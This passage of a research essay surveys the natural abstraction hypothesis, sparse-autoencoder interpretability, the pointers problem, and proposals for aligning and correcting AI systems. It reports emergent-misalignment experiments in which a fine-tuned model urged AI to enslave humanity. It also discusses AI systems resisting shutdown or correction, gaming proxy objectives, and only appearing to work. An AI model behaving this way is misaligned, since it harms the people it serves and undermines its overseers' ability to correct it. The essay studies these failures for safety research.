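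Defenders of natural abstractions can reply that every real learner has limits. If the result looks random to all of them, as in the second system, they have no useful concepts to disagree about. A good shortcut, when one exists, is useful to learners with widely different amounts of computing power. For example, a lone glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 400 steps it has moved 100 cells. Simulating those steps on a grid of 200 by 200 cells takes 16 million cell updates. Even a learner able to run the simulation would avoid nearly all of that work by using the concept of a glider.

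This reply answers only part of the objection, because learners with different amounts of computing power can still learn different things from the same data. Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games, with each record giving either the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. With little computing power, models learned about the same amount of structure from both orders. With more, they learned more when the final position came first, perhaps because working out the moves from it requires a deeper understanding of the board. A more powerful learner may therefore have concepts that a weaker one lacks, and the order of the data can affect which concepts it forms.

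### Scale and senses

Learners also differ in the data they receive. Ordinary cameras record the wavelengths that people can see, at resolutions that suit human eyes, so a network trained on photographs has the same limits. A learner that could sense only individual molecules, or only whole galaxies, might form concepts that don't combine neatly with ours.

Optics shows how concepts from neighbouring scales can fail to fit together. Treating light as rays works for most everyday purposes, but ray theory predicts infinite brightness along the curve of light that a lamp makes inside a coffee cup. The actual brightness is finite, and close up the curve has fine fringes that only a wave theory can explain. Nobody could reach the concept of a wave just by describing rays in more detail.

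Even the standard example of a natural abstraction, a gas, involves some choices. To calculate its entropy in classical physics, one divides the possible positions and velocities of the molecules into small cells and counts the arrangements. The size of the cells is arbitrary, and halving their width in every direction adds six bits per molecule to the entropy. This choice does not affect temperature, because temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy, and the extra bits are the same at every energy.

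The choice of which molecules to tell apart matters more. Suppose a partition separates equal amounts of two gases at the same temperature and pressure, and only Alice has an instrument that can distinguish them. When someone removes the partition, Bob sees no change. For Alice, the entropy rises by one bit per molecule, and she has lost the chance to get work from the mixing. The physicist E. T. Jaynes used cases like this to argue that entropy depends on which variables an experimenter can observe and control.

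The usual reply is that the hypothesis concerns agents in the same environment, with access to roughly the same data. If Bob borrows Alice's instrument, he has good reason to adopt her distinction. In his exchange with Wentworth, Soto extends this to agents that build their own instruments. People can't see infrared light, but they can make thermal cameras. As agents extend their senses, their initial differences should matter less.

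This is a good answer to the objection about senses for agents that investigate the world as scientists do. It is a weaker answer about scale, because an instrument can reveal the fringes in a coffee cup without showing how to relate rays to waves. It also doesn't answer the objection about senses for learners that can't seek new data, such as a network that has finished training on photographs and can't decide to build a thermal camera.

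Adding conditions to answer objections weakens the hypothesis. If two learners must have the same environment, similar senses and computing power, and similarly broad goals, the hypothesis comes close to saying that similar learners form similar concepts, which hardly anyone would deny. It remains interesting only if concepts change slowly as the learners become more different. Soto considers defining a natural abstraction as one that is a good summary for most observers on average, but notes that this definition would be of little use if observers' concepts varied widely. How widely they vary has to be measured and can't be settled by philosophical argument.

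## Direct tests of the hypothesis and searches for natural concepts inside networks

Wentworth's 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed an experiment for each of his three claims. To test abstractability and human-compatibility, he would look in a detailed simulation for compact summaries that people would recognise. To test convergence, he would train a learner in a simulated world whose abstractions he already knew, then look for those abstractions inside the learner. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", a program that could list the natural abstractions of any environment in a standard form. If the hypothesis is right, the program's list for the real world should consist of things people have words for.

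Nobody has built the thermometer. Wentworth's only detailed published result from these experiments concerns abstractability, in an artificial system.

### A simulation with 50,000 variables

*Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021) describes a network of 50,000 variables scattered over a plane and linked to their near neighbours. Each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that influence it, plus independent Gaussian noise. Wentworth chose small neighbourhoods far apart and asked how many numbers it takes to summarise all the information one neighbourhood contains about another.

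In a linear Gaussian system, the table of covariances between two neighbourhoods answers this. Suppose a hidden influence with variance 1 affects X1, X2 and X3 with strengths 1, 2 and 3, and affects Y1 and Y2 with strengths 4 and 5. Each variable also has its own noise, of equal size. The covariances are:

| | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 4 | 5 |
| X2 | 8 | 10 |
| X3 | 12 | 15 |

Every row is a multiple of the first, so the table has only one pattern, and the single number X1 + 2X2 + 3X3 contains all the information in the X variables about the Y variables. *Singular value decomposition* breaks any such table into patterns and gives each a size, called its singular value. The summary needs one dimension for each nonzero singular value.

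Wentworth compared two neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables and found at most seven nonzero singular values, and probably only three. Comparing the first neighbourhood with a third gave at most eight, and again probably three. The two leading patterns in the first neighbourhood were almost the same in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996. So the summary was small, and most of it didn't depend on which neighbourhood the first was compared with. Enlarging a neighbourhood increased the number of variables on its boundary but not the size of the summary.

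This is good evidence that local interactions can produce compact summaries. When Wentworth linked the variables at random, so that few were far apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 dimensions and agreed less reliably. He also chose the strength of the links to make the test hard. With weaker links, noise would have erased all information about distant variables, and with stronger ones, the whole network would have moved together.

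The exact count is less certain. Wentworth treated singular values below about a hundred-millionth of the largest as numerical error, so the method could miss a weak but real connection. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that it would be better to ask how much information each extra dimension adds, since the gains might shrink gradually and never reach zero. Another pointed out that the result provides little evidence about human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network. The simulation also contained no system that, like an animal or a thermostat, adjusts some of its parts to hold others steady.

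### Where the programme of tests stopped

Wentworth planned to extend the method to more realistic systems by treating each small region of a system's behaviour as roughly linear. In a September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he explained why this failed. A chaotic system moves far from its starting point before returning close to it, and what happens along the way determines which information survives. A chaotic system and a non-chaotic one can behave identically within a small region, so studying that region alone cannot show which information chaos will erase. Calculating the answer by brute force is infeasible for all but small systems.

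Wentworth turned to the telephone theorem and the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem to look for a shortcut. He thought he was close to a program that could extract the abstractions from a simulation, but it had not appeared by the end of 2022. He and another researcher had each tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, and both attempts basically failed. Wentworth reported more success with "local" abstractions in a network that generates images, but he had not written up the experiment, so it is hard to give that result much weight.

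The programme does not seem to have published a test of human-compatibility or convergence of the kind it planned in 2021. Researchers outside it have run experiments close to the proposed convergence test. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. A second, small network could read the state of the board from the transformer's activity, getting under 2% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when the transformer was untrained.

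Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the transformer represented each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white, as people would and as the researchers first had. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions. The experiment therefore supports convergence on what information to keep, but shows that a learner can divide that information differently from a person.

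### Looking for natural latents in data

Researchers can calculate natural latents when they know the probability distribution. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* develops the redrawing method described earlier and applies it to normal distributions. The calculation takes the covariances of the observables and returns the covariances between the observables and the latent. Real data don't come with a known distribution, so searching for natural latents in them requires a different method.

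In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell suggested searching data sets for three measured variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The variables X1, X2 and Λ meet this condition if Λ is a stochastic natural latent whose three errors, one for mediation and two for redundancy, are all zero. Λ then has no special role and could itself be measured.

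Three batches of ten tosses from the hidden coin would pass the test. Any two batches share nearly 1 bit of information, but at most about 0.003 bits once the third is known. Three single tosses would do much worse, because any two share 0.32 bits and still share 0.09 bits once the third is known. Pixels and words are often more like single tosses than like batches, so a researcher would have to decide how to group them before searching. She would also have to discard unrelated variables, since these pass trivially. Even 100 groups would give 161,700 triples to check.

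After finding a triple, the researcher would calculate the quantity on which all three variables agree, such as the identity of the coin. No practical general method exists for this step, even after the proof of August 2026. Nobody appears to have published the results of such a search.

In a smaller experiment, *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates* applied singular value decomposition to the successive changes that training made to a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Over ten runs of 400 samples each, an average of 92.5 singular values exceeded the chosen threshold. The post offers natural abstraction and uninformative quirks of linear algebra as possible explanations, but the experiment doesn't show which is correct.

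Wentworth and Lorell have since changed their approach more than once. The 2024 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth's annual account of his research, proposed building a product and learning from its users whether the theory worked. The 2025 update describes training networks of several designs on images or video, working out what each represents, and looking for agreement. Wentworth and Lorell call that work "wide open".

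### Sparse autoencoders

Other researchers were already looking for concepts inside networks, mostly without reference to natural latents. Single units are poor candidates for concepts because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A layer of 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, so the network can represent many concepts this way if few are active at once.

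A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that tries to recover these directions from the activity of the first. Given an activity vector x, it assigns a strength fᵢ, which is zero or positive, to each entry in a dictionary of directions, and rebuilds the activity as

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction for entry i, with length 1, and b is a constant vector. In the standard version, training minimises

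‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. TopK versions instead allow a fixed number of entries to be active at a time. Researchers call the entries *features* and usually label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Sparsity may let the method avoid the rotation problem in factor analysis. Strengths that are usually zero are far from Gaussian, and blending them would produce features that are active more often, so sparsity favors some directions over others. If those directions were the network's natural concepts, separately trained dictionaries should contain the same ones.

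### How far dictionaries agree

Sparse autoencoders often learn different features even when they are trained on the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred. Those roughly 39,000 features are far more than random directions would match by chance, so the dictionaries do capture some real structure in the network. But because most features change with the random seed, no one dictionary can be the definitive list of the model's concepts.

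Better training can improve agreement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. This is compatible with the 30% figure, which counts only the pairs similar enough to pass as the same feature, because a high average can include many pairs that differ in detail.

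The features found also depend on the dictionary's size. Anthropic trained three dictionaries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The one with 1 million features had a single feature for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that larger dictionaries contain some features much like those in smaller ones and some that are entirely new. Combining features from dictionaries of several sizes gave better reconstructions than a single dictionary with the same number of features, though usually with more features active at once.

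Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the features in large ones are not basic units. They trained another autoencoder on a dictionary's directions, which split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The penalty on strengths helps explain this behaviour. Suppose a network represents a poodle by adding a "dog" direction to a "poodle" direction at right angles to it, each with strength 1. A dictionary that used both features would incur a penalty of 2λ. If it instead stored the sum of the two directions as one feature, it could reproduce the activity exactly with a strength of √2, and the penalty would be only about 1.41λ. The "dog" feature would then not activate for poodles, and a researcher who relied on it would conclude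 that the network doesn't represent poodles as dogs. Researchers call this *absorption*. Because of it, an autoencoder can misdescribe a network's concepts even if the network stores them exactly as the method assumes.

Comparisons between networks are closer to a test of convergence. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared a transformer with Mamba, a language model with a very different design, and found that most features in one had counterparts in the other that tended to respond to the same pieces of text. Many features respond to a particular word or phrase. Representing these is useful to any model of the same text, so such matches are weak evidence for shared abstract concepts.

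Dictionaries also miss part of what a network uses. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the original activity with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that a simple readout trained on labelled examples detected harmful requests better than dictionary features did. The model evidently held the information in an accessible form, but the dictionary had not isolated it.

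All this counts against the dictionaries more than against the natural abstraction hypothesis. If two dictionaries disagree about a single network, the cause can't be that the network learned two sets of concepts. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* distinguishes a model's own features from the ones a dictionary finds. A model's own features should be a property of its weights, recognisable without the full training data, and it is unclear whether dictionary features meet that standard. The method may also be suited to the wrong kind of variable. It favours features that are usually zero, so it is poorly suited to finding summaries like the temperature and pressure of a gas, which are useful because they always apply.

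### Features and the conditions for a natural latent

Whether a dictionary feature meets Wentworth and Lorell's conditions depends on the choice of observables. For a language model, these could be the two halves of a passage. Either half of a French passage reveals the language, so a feature for French text would nearly satisfy redundancy. A feature for the word "umbrella" would not, because a half without the word doesn't show whether the other half contains it.

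Hardly any single feature could satisfy mediation. For example, knowing that a passage is in French doesn't account for the topic and author its two halves share. A single feature could at best be one component of a natural latent. Mediation is therefore a test for a whole set of features, which together would have to account for everything the halves share.

A researcher could check both conditions, at least roughly. To test redundancy, she could train a predictor to guess from each half of the passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it. To test mediation, she could give a language model the strengths of all the features and measure how much its predictions of the second half improve when it also sees the first. A large improvement would mean that the features had left out much of what the halves share. A small improvement would be weaker evidence that the features had captured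 it, because the model might fail to use relevant information in the first half.

The observables could also be the activity of two networks that receive the same input. Redundancy would then require that the feature can be inferred from either network alone, which is close to what the matching studies measure. But a correlation can make a match look better than it is. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of words, and its counterpart in the other network is active equally often and overlaps with it 90% of the time. Their correlation is 0.90, yet about a fifth of the feature's entropy (0.016 of 0.081 bits) remains unresolved given the counterpart. This error should be compared with the feature's own entropy, because a feature this rare would have an error of only 0.081 bits even if the other network carried no information about it.

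No one seems to have published a test of whether dictionary features meet either condition. Kirchner came closest by using the condensation score to compare methods of extracting features, but this measured how economically each method described the text and did not test whether individual features were natural.

### Labels that make features seem real

Everitt's warning about naming statistical factors also applies to dictionary features. The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* recalls Stephen Jay Gould's history of intelligence testing, in which Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt used factor analysis to find a single quantity behind many test scores. Gould called treating such a quantity as a real thing in people's heads *reification*. *Language Models and Automated Reification*, a post by one of the essay's authors, argues that interpretability researchers have automated this step. Factor analysis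 finds something in almost any data, because in the social sciences nearly everything correlates with everything else. Psychologists had to come up with their own interpretations of their factors, but an interpretability researcher can ask a language model, which will supply a plausible label even for factors drawn from unrelated facts about oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Automated scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A random transformer has learned nothing, so the meaning of its features must come from patterns in the text it receives. A convincing label for a feature is therefore no evidence that the network has learned a concept.

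A feature's label may still be accurate, and researchers can test it by strengthening the feature and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as the label implies. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude 3 Sonnet began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature's direction affects what the model writes about. Slightly different directions would probably have much the same effect, though, so the experiment doesn't show that this feature is one of the network's own units.

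### A test that the hypothesis could fail

A reviewer of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* complained that it did not explain what would count as success or failure. Finding a natural latent inside a network would be weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the input determines the latent, and a powerful enough readout could recover it from any network that preserves its input, even an untrained one. A useful test would have to compare natural latents with other variables that the network represents just as clearly.

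Researchers could simulate 20 worlds with known physical rules and fix two regions of each world as the observables. They would first measure how large a summary of one region must be to keep what that region reveals about the other. If the summary grew in proportion to the region, abstractability would fail for that world. If a world had a compact natural latent, they would train two networks to predict what happens next in it, using different architectures and training objectives and no human labels. Both networks would see the whole world.

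For each natural latent, the researchers would choose a decoy variable that a simple readout of the first network recovers just as accurately. The decoy would concern only one region, so it would fail redundancy. They would then try to locate both variables in the second network from the same small number of examples, subtracting the score from an untrained network. If the conditions for a natural latent predict which concepts learners share, the natural latents should be easier to find than their decoys. If the conditions are irrelevant, the natural latents should be easier to find in about half of the 20 comparisons, with only about a 2% chance of being easier in 15 or more.

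Experimenters could use the same variables to test human-compatibility. Volunteers would see a handful of examples and learn to sort clips of each world, by the natural latent in some trials and by the decoy in others. If they learned to sort by the natural latents faster, that would favour the hypothesis.

The researchers would have to fix the observables, the permitted errors and the range of networks in advance, or a defender could blame any failure on how the world was divided into observables or on the kind of learner tested. If the decoys did as well as the natural latents, the mathematical account would have failed to predict what learners share. The broader hypothesis could still be true if the networks agreed on some other compact set of variables, but it would be much less plausible if the variables they represented changed with every new architecture or objective.

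## Using natural concepts to specify an AI system's goals

If experiments like these succeeded, designers could try to specify AI systems' goals using the concepts that learners share. They need a method like this because people mostly care about things in the world rather than sensor readings. For example, a woman whose friend disappeared ten years ago may want him to be alive and happy, even if she will never find out whether he is.

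Training an AI system on people's judgements can miss what they want when they can't see all the relevant facts. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines a system that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a country that gets little news coverage. She would rank all of those worlds last if she knew about the genocide, but she marks down only the few whose pictures show mass graves. The system could then favour worlds in which the killing stays out of the news.

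Wentworth states the problem for an idealised person who chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(Z) | do(a)].

Here u measures how good an outcome is, and Z stands for latents in her model of the world, such as whether her friend is happy. The *pointers problem* is to work out which variables in the world, or in an AI system's model, correspond to Z. A system that uses her model inherits her mistakes, but if it uses its own, some of her latents may have no counterpart. For instance, someone might care about the happiness of ghosts, which an accurate model wouldn't contain. Her behaviour isn't enough to determine what she values, because she may care about strangers her choices will never affect.

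The natural abstraction hypothesis would solve part of this problem. If "person" and "happy" are natural abstractions, an accurate model should contain counterparts to them, even if it differs greatly from hers in other ways.

One commenter thought that language might solve the rest, since an advanced system would know what people mean by their words. Wentworth replied by describing a system trained to maximise how often he presses a button. He offers to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The system may understand exactly what he wants and still produce a design with harmful side effects that he won't notice until after he presses it. The commenter answered that this is a separate problem, about motivation. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) also distinguishes several problems that people had discussed under one name. The distinction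 between understanding and motivation is important because today's language models usually interpret ordinary requests correctly, which is evidence about what they represent but not about what they would pursue.

### Redirecting a system's search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes to deal with motivation directly, in three steps:

1. Find the trained system's internal concept for the chosen target, such as what the user intends.
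2. Find the system's general-purpose search process, the part that takes a goal and looks for plans to achieve it.
3. Rewrite the input to the search so that the concept becomes its goal.

The first step assumes that the system has the concept and that researchers can recognise it. Wentworth expects this step to be more like writing the target in the system's internal language than picking an item from a list. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to write than "human values". *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) objects that even if the right concepts exist, they may be very fuzzy. Today's dictionaries of features miss much of what a network represents, so they are not yet reliable enough for this step.

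The second step assumes that the system has a search process that works for many goals. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a critic pointed out that a system that can perform only 10¹⁵ computing operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It must use learned shortcuts to pick out a few promising ones, and those shortcuts may suit only the old goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose tables of winning endgames would be useless if its goal concerned the number of its pawns.

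Wentworth answered that some shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. Ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which helps in finding a route between any two points. He added that people switch goals all the time, and gave the example of someone he knew who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and, on another occasion, ship books abroad by Christmas. The critic accepted that redirection might work for a system built this way, but expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training.

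Experiments on a small network give the proposal limited support. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network that moves a simulated mouse through mazes towards cheese. It identified 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position, and changing them partly controlled where the mouse went. But a position in a maze is a far simpler target than a person's intention, and the researchers did not have to isolate a search process.

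The third step works only if the system keeps pursuing its new goal. Wentworth expects that designers would have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, starting when it is only partly formed, so that the system doesn't pursue a harmful goal first. Success would solve *inner alignment*, the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its designers chose. Designers would still have to choose a good goal, which is the problem of *outer alignment*.

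### Alignment by default

The same outcome might happen without anyone editing the system. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a system that forms a simple internal representation of human values while learning to predict the world. People then train it on feedback about what they want. This feedback is only a proxy for their values, since raters reward what looks good to them, but the system could score well by using the representation it already has.

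This requires feedback that is accurate enough to pick out human values, but too noisy for the system to do better by modelling the raters' mistakes. Wentworth warns that there may be no level of accuracy that meets both conditions.

He put the chance of the first stage at about 70%, and the chance of the second, given the first, at 10–20%. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, and he settled on about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long term. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that he considered motivation a much bigger obstacle than representation. He thought the most likely failure was that the system would learn to look as if it were working.

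### What people value and "human values"

Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that the things people value, such as other people, trees and freedom, are natural abstractions. The second is that "human values" as a whole is a natural abstraction. The third is that a system that has the concept of human values will act on those values.

The 2020 post supported the claim about human values as a whole by analogy. The concept "tree" summarises a tree's branching pattern, among other things, and Wentworth expected the concept "human" to summarise human values similarly. He later explained that his 70% estimate covered both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the claim about the things people value, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values are a natural abstraction in their own right, mainly because values differ between cultures. Even if a system learns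 the concept of human values, it may not act on it, just as an actor can understand a murderer's motives without wanting to kill anyone.

Moral disagreement is more of a problem for "human values" than for the things people value. Suppose a couple gets a civil divorce and a Catholic annulment. A priest may say they were never married, while a neighbour says they were. Both know about the ceremony, the legal documents and the years the couple lived together, but they weigh these facts differently. The priest and the neighbour could hardly disagree about the marriage unless they shared many concepts.

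The conditions for a natural latent suggest what "human values" could include. If each person's values are one observable, a redund must be recoverable from any one person, so it can contain only what nearly everyone shares, such as an aversion to pain. It would give no guidance on a dispute about marriage. It also couldn't explain why people in one culture share values that outsiders lack, so it would fail mediation. A condensation, with some latents for everyone and others for particular groups, would fit human values better than a single natural latent.

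A defender can reply that any system that predicts people well must represent their goals, even where these differ. To predict what a young cousin will do in ten years, for example, it helps to have some idea of what he will come to value. This is a good reason to expect such representations, but several of them could serve as the target. What people pursue, what they say they value and what they would endorse after more thought all help with prediction, and they can conflict. Wentworth jokes in the AXRP interview that he is sceptical when someone names kale salad as a favourite food. Designers would have to decide which of these representations to use, because the hypothesis doesn't specify one.

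### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Some recent experiments may bear on whether AI systems have compact concepts of good and bad conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a request for code was answered with code that contained security flaws, without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. When the requests in the training data explained that the flawed code was for a security class, the effect almost disappeared.

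Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that much of this change ran along one direction in a model's activations. Removing a direction found in one fine-tuned model also suppressed misbehaviour in models trained on different harmful advice. In 2026 they reported that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour if training penalises changes elsewhere, but that the broad change is more stable and fits the training examples more efficiently.

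One reading, the most encouraging for the hypothesis, is that the models already had a compact, broad concept of bad conduct, and the narrow training examples activated it. If so, this is the mechanism that alignment by default relies on, but with a bad concept selected instead of a good one. A few thousand examples of good conduct might then select an equally broad concept of good.

Another explanation is that models learn to imitate kinds of author. Someone who hides flaws in a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways, while someone who writes flawed code for a class is not. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift with no moral content. After training on outdated names for birds, a model answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and cited the telegraph as a recent invention. Broad changes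 in behavior therefore don't require a special concept of good and bad.

Developers may also have created the compact concept themselves. They train assistants to avoid many kinds of harm at once, which could lead the models to associate those harms with one another, and fine-tuning might undo this training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues later found the effect in a model without such training.

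The author reading explains more of the results, but both readings could be true, since a malicious character may be one of the things a model represents compactly. On either reading, the evidence for convergence is weaker than it looks, because the models that shared a direction were all versions of one original model, and all the models had learned from human writing. The direction might track how people write villains. If so, it would be a poor guide to situations that no author has described.

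### Whether corrigibility is a natural concept

Because human values are so hard to target, some researchers prefer *corrigibility*, a system's readiness to let people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. In *CAST* ("Corrigibility as Singular Target", 2024), Max Harms argued that obedience, openness and willingness to be shut down all follow from one fairly simple property. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe this property as giving designated people the power to guide, correct and control the system. They want it to override every other objective, because almost any other goal gives a system some reason to resist correction.

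*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers another reason to think that corrigibility is natural. Suppose a cook only cares about baking one cake. He doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if he goes out to buy cocoa, he has to avoid breaking the eggs on the way, because he still needs them. A goal that serves a larger goal therefore comes with constraints against spoiling the other steps toward that larger goal.

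In a restaurant, these constraints also involve other people. A chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting ingredients. He also puts the eggs where the other chefs will find them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building a system whose highest goals have constraints like these. If the constraints are similar for most goals, such a system would avoid interfering with people and keep its actions easy to understand.

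A critic replied that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. A system that merely valued generally useful resources might fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots, and then guard them from people. Wentworth and Lorell answered that the constraints would forbid this if it interfered with a wide range of other goals, and would require the system to leave its resources available to others. That answer is reasonable if the constraints exist, but Wentworth and Lorell left defining them to future research. The kitchen examples explain why a subgoal should accept correction from the goal it serves, but not yet why a powerful system would count human goals among those it must not obstruct.

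Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that corrigibility is a natural concept. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI system's concept of electrons matched ours, but he expects more difference in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. Whether something is "easy to understand", for example, depends on who has to understand it. He places corrigibility and human values in this group. Wentworth agrees that a system wouldn't apply "easy to understand" to itself as people do, but thinks it might still represent what humans find easy to understand, as a fact about humans. He also thinks the behaviour corrigibility requires could perhaps be described without reference to the system's own workings.

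Part of this dispute arises because "natural" can describe either a behaviour or a concept. Resisting shutdown helps with almost any other goal, so corrigible behaviour is unnatural for most systems that pursue goals. The concept of corrigibility could still be simple, just as celibacy is easy to define even though few people practise it.

Harms's attempt to write a formula for power shows how hard it is to turn an intuition into a definition. He proposed measuring a person's power as the difference between two averages. The first is how well things turn out, by some set of values, when the person acts on those values. The second is how well they turn out, by the same values, when the person acts on another set drawn at random. He later found that a system could score well by this measure and still ruin the world. When the two sets of values coincide, the two terms cancel, so making outcomes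 terrible in that case doesn't lower the system's score. That is the case that would arise in practice, because people's actions usually match their values. The failure removes what had seemed the best evidence that anyone could state the concept precisely, though it doesn't prove that the concept is unnatural. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms said there had been essentially no experimental work on his proposal.

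Designers may not need to find a natural concept of corrigibility if they can build the property in. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version. The system predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving up any reward, and the method uses those predictions to remove the incentive to resist those changes. The method relies on reward predictions and designated channels for correction, which designers can specify without locating "corrigibility" inside the system.

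### How a good concept could fail as a goal

A concept that describes things well may fail when a system optimises for it. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is bad but scores higher on a proxy for the concept than every good plan. A system that picks the highest-scoring of ten random plans has about a 1% chance of choosing a bad one. If it picks from 10,000, the chance is over 99.99%.

The guarantee that natural latents translate between agents doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the average error. If Alice's concept and Bob's disagree about one case in a million, knowing one leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the other. But a search through 100 million typical plans would include about 100 on which they disagree, and the highest-rated plan could easily be one of them.

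One reply is that redirection avoids the proxy by targeting the concept itself. This helps with errors in human feedback, but a learned concept is least reliable in situations unlike those the system learned from, and a powerful search may explore such situations. Another reply is that designers could limit how much the system may change the world. Wentworth accepts that this could reduce the danger, but says in the AXRP interview that it would also make the system less useful. If people asked for a material that took huge amounts of energy to produce, a system designed to have little impact would make as little of it as it could.

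A target can also lose its meaning as the system learns. A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* suggested that a system's concept of a fusion generator might come to cover only the most efficient way to produce fusion, while an engineer's concept includes safety rules. A search aimed at the system's concept would then optimize for something the engineer did not intend. As with scientific theories, the translation guarantee is weaker if the system's predictions change along with its concepts. Designers could locate the target again after each change if they noticed the change and still controlled the system.

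Abram Demski suggests that a system should learn how people themselves want to handle such changes. For example, people who discover that ghosts don't exist have to decide what, if anything, to do about their concern for them. Wentworth agrees that cases with no clear counterpart need something like this, though he expects them to be rare. The suggestion is sensible, but "how people would want to revise their concepts" is itself a latent that the system must represent and act on, and Yudkowsky considers reflective concepts like this one the least likely to match ours.

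Wentworth says that redirecting the search isn't robust enough to try on a system far more intelligent than people, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He would prefer a target where small errors would do less damage. This is the main attraction of corrigibility, because a system that was slightly wrong but still mostly accepted correction might help its designers find the mistake.

Harms still considers corrigibility the best target, but he has become less confident that designers could approach it by gradually fixing a system's flaws. Two systems can behave almost alike and have very different internal designs, so removing the last flaw might require building a new system. Designers may also fix every flaw they can see while others remain. A mechanic who stops an engine's grinding noise can drive the car to check that the fault is gone. The equivalent test of a sufficiently powerful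 AI system could do irreversible harm, so designers would need a theory good enough to work out what to check beforehand.

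## The research programme's record and the dispute over its value

Since 2019, when he published his first posts on abstraction, Wentworth has been working towards a theory that designers could use to decide what to check. In April 2021 he announced the project to test the hypothesis, and later that year he published the telephone theorem and the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. He then turned from information that matters far away to redundant information. Natural latents followed in late 2023, mainly because the older mathematics handled approximation badly.

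For most of this time, one or two people worked on the programme. David Lorell was working with Wentworth by late 2023, and Wentworth estimates that this roughly tripled his own productivity. Harwood and Gillen checked a proof in 2025. Eisenstat developed condensation, a separate theory with much the same aim, and Demski explained and extended it.

Short funded programmes supported some of the outside work. Lang worked on the 2023 review as a scholar in SERI MATS, which trains alignment researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, paid for a fellowship that led to the critique *Abstractions are not Natural*. In March 2026, researchers at a residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad, two organisations that support this kind of research, connected condensations to natural latents.

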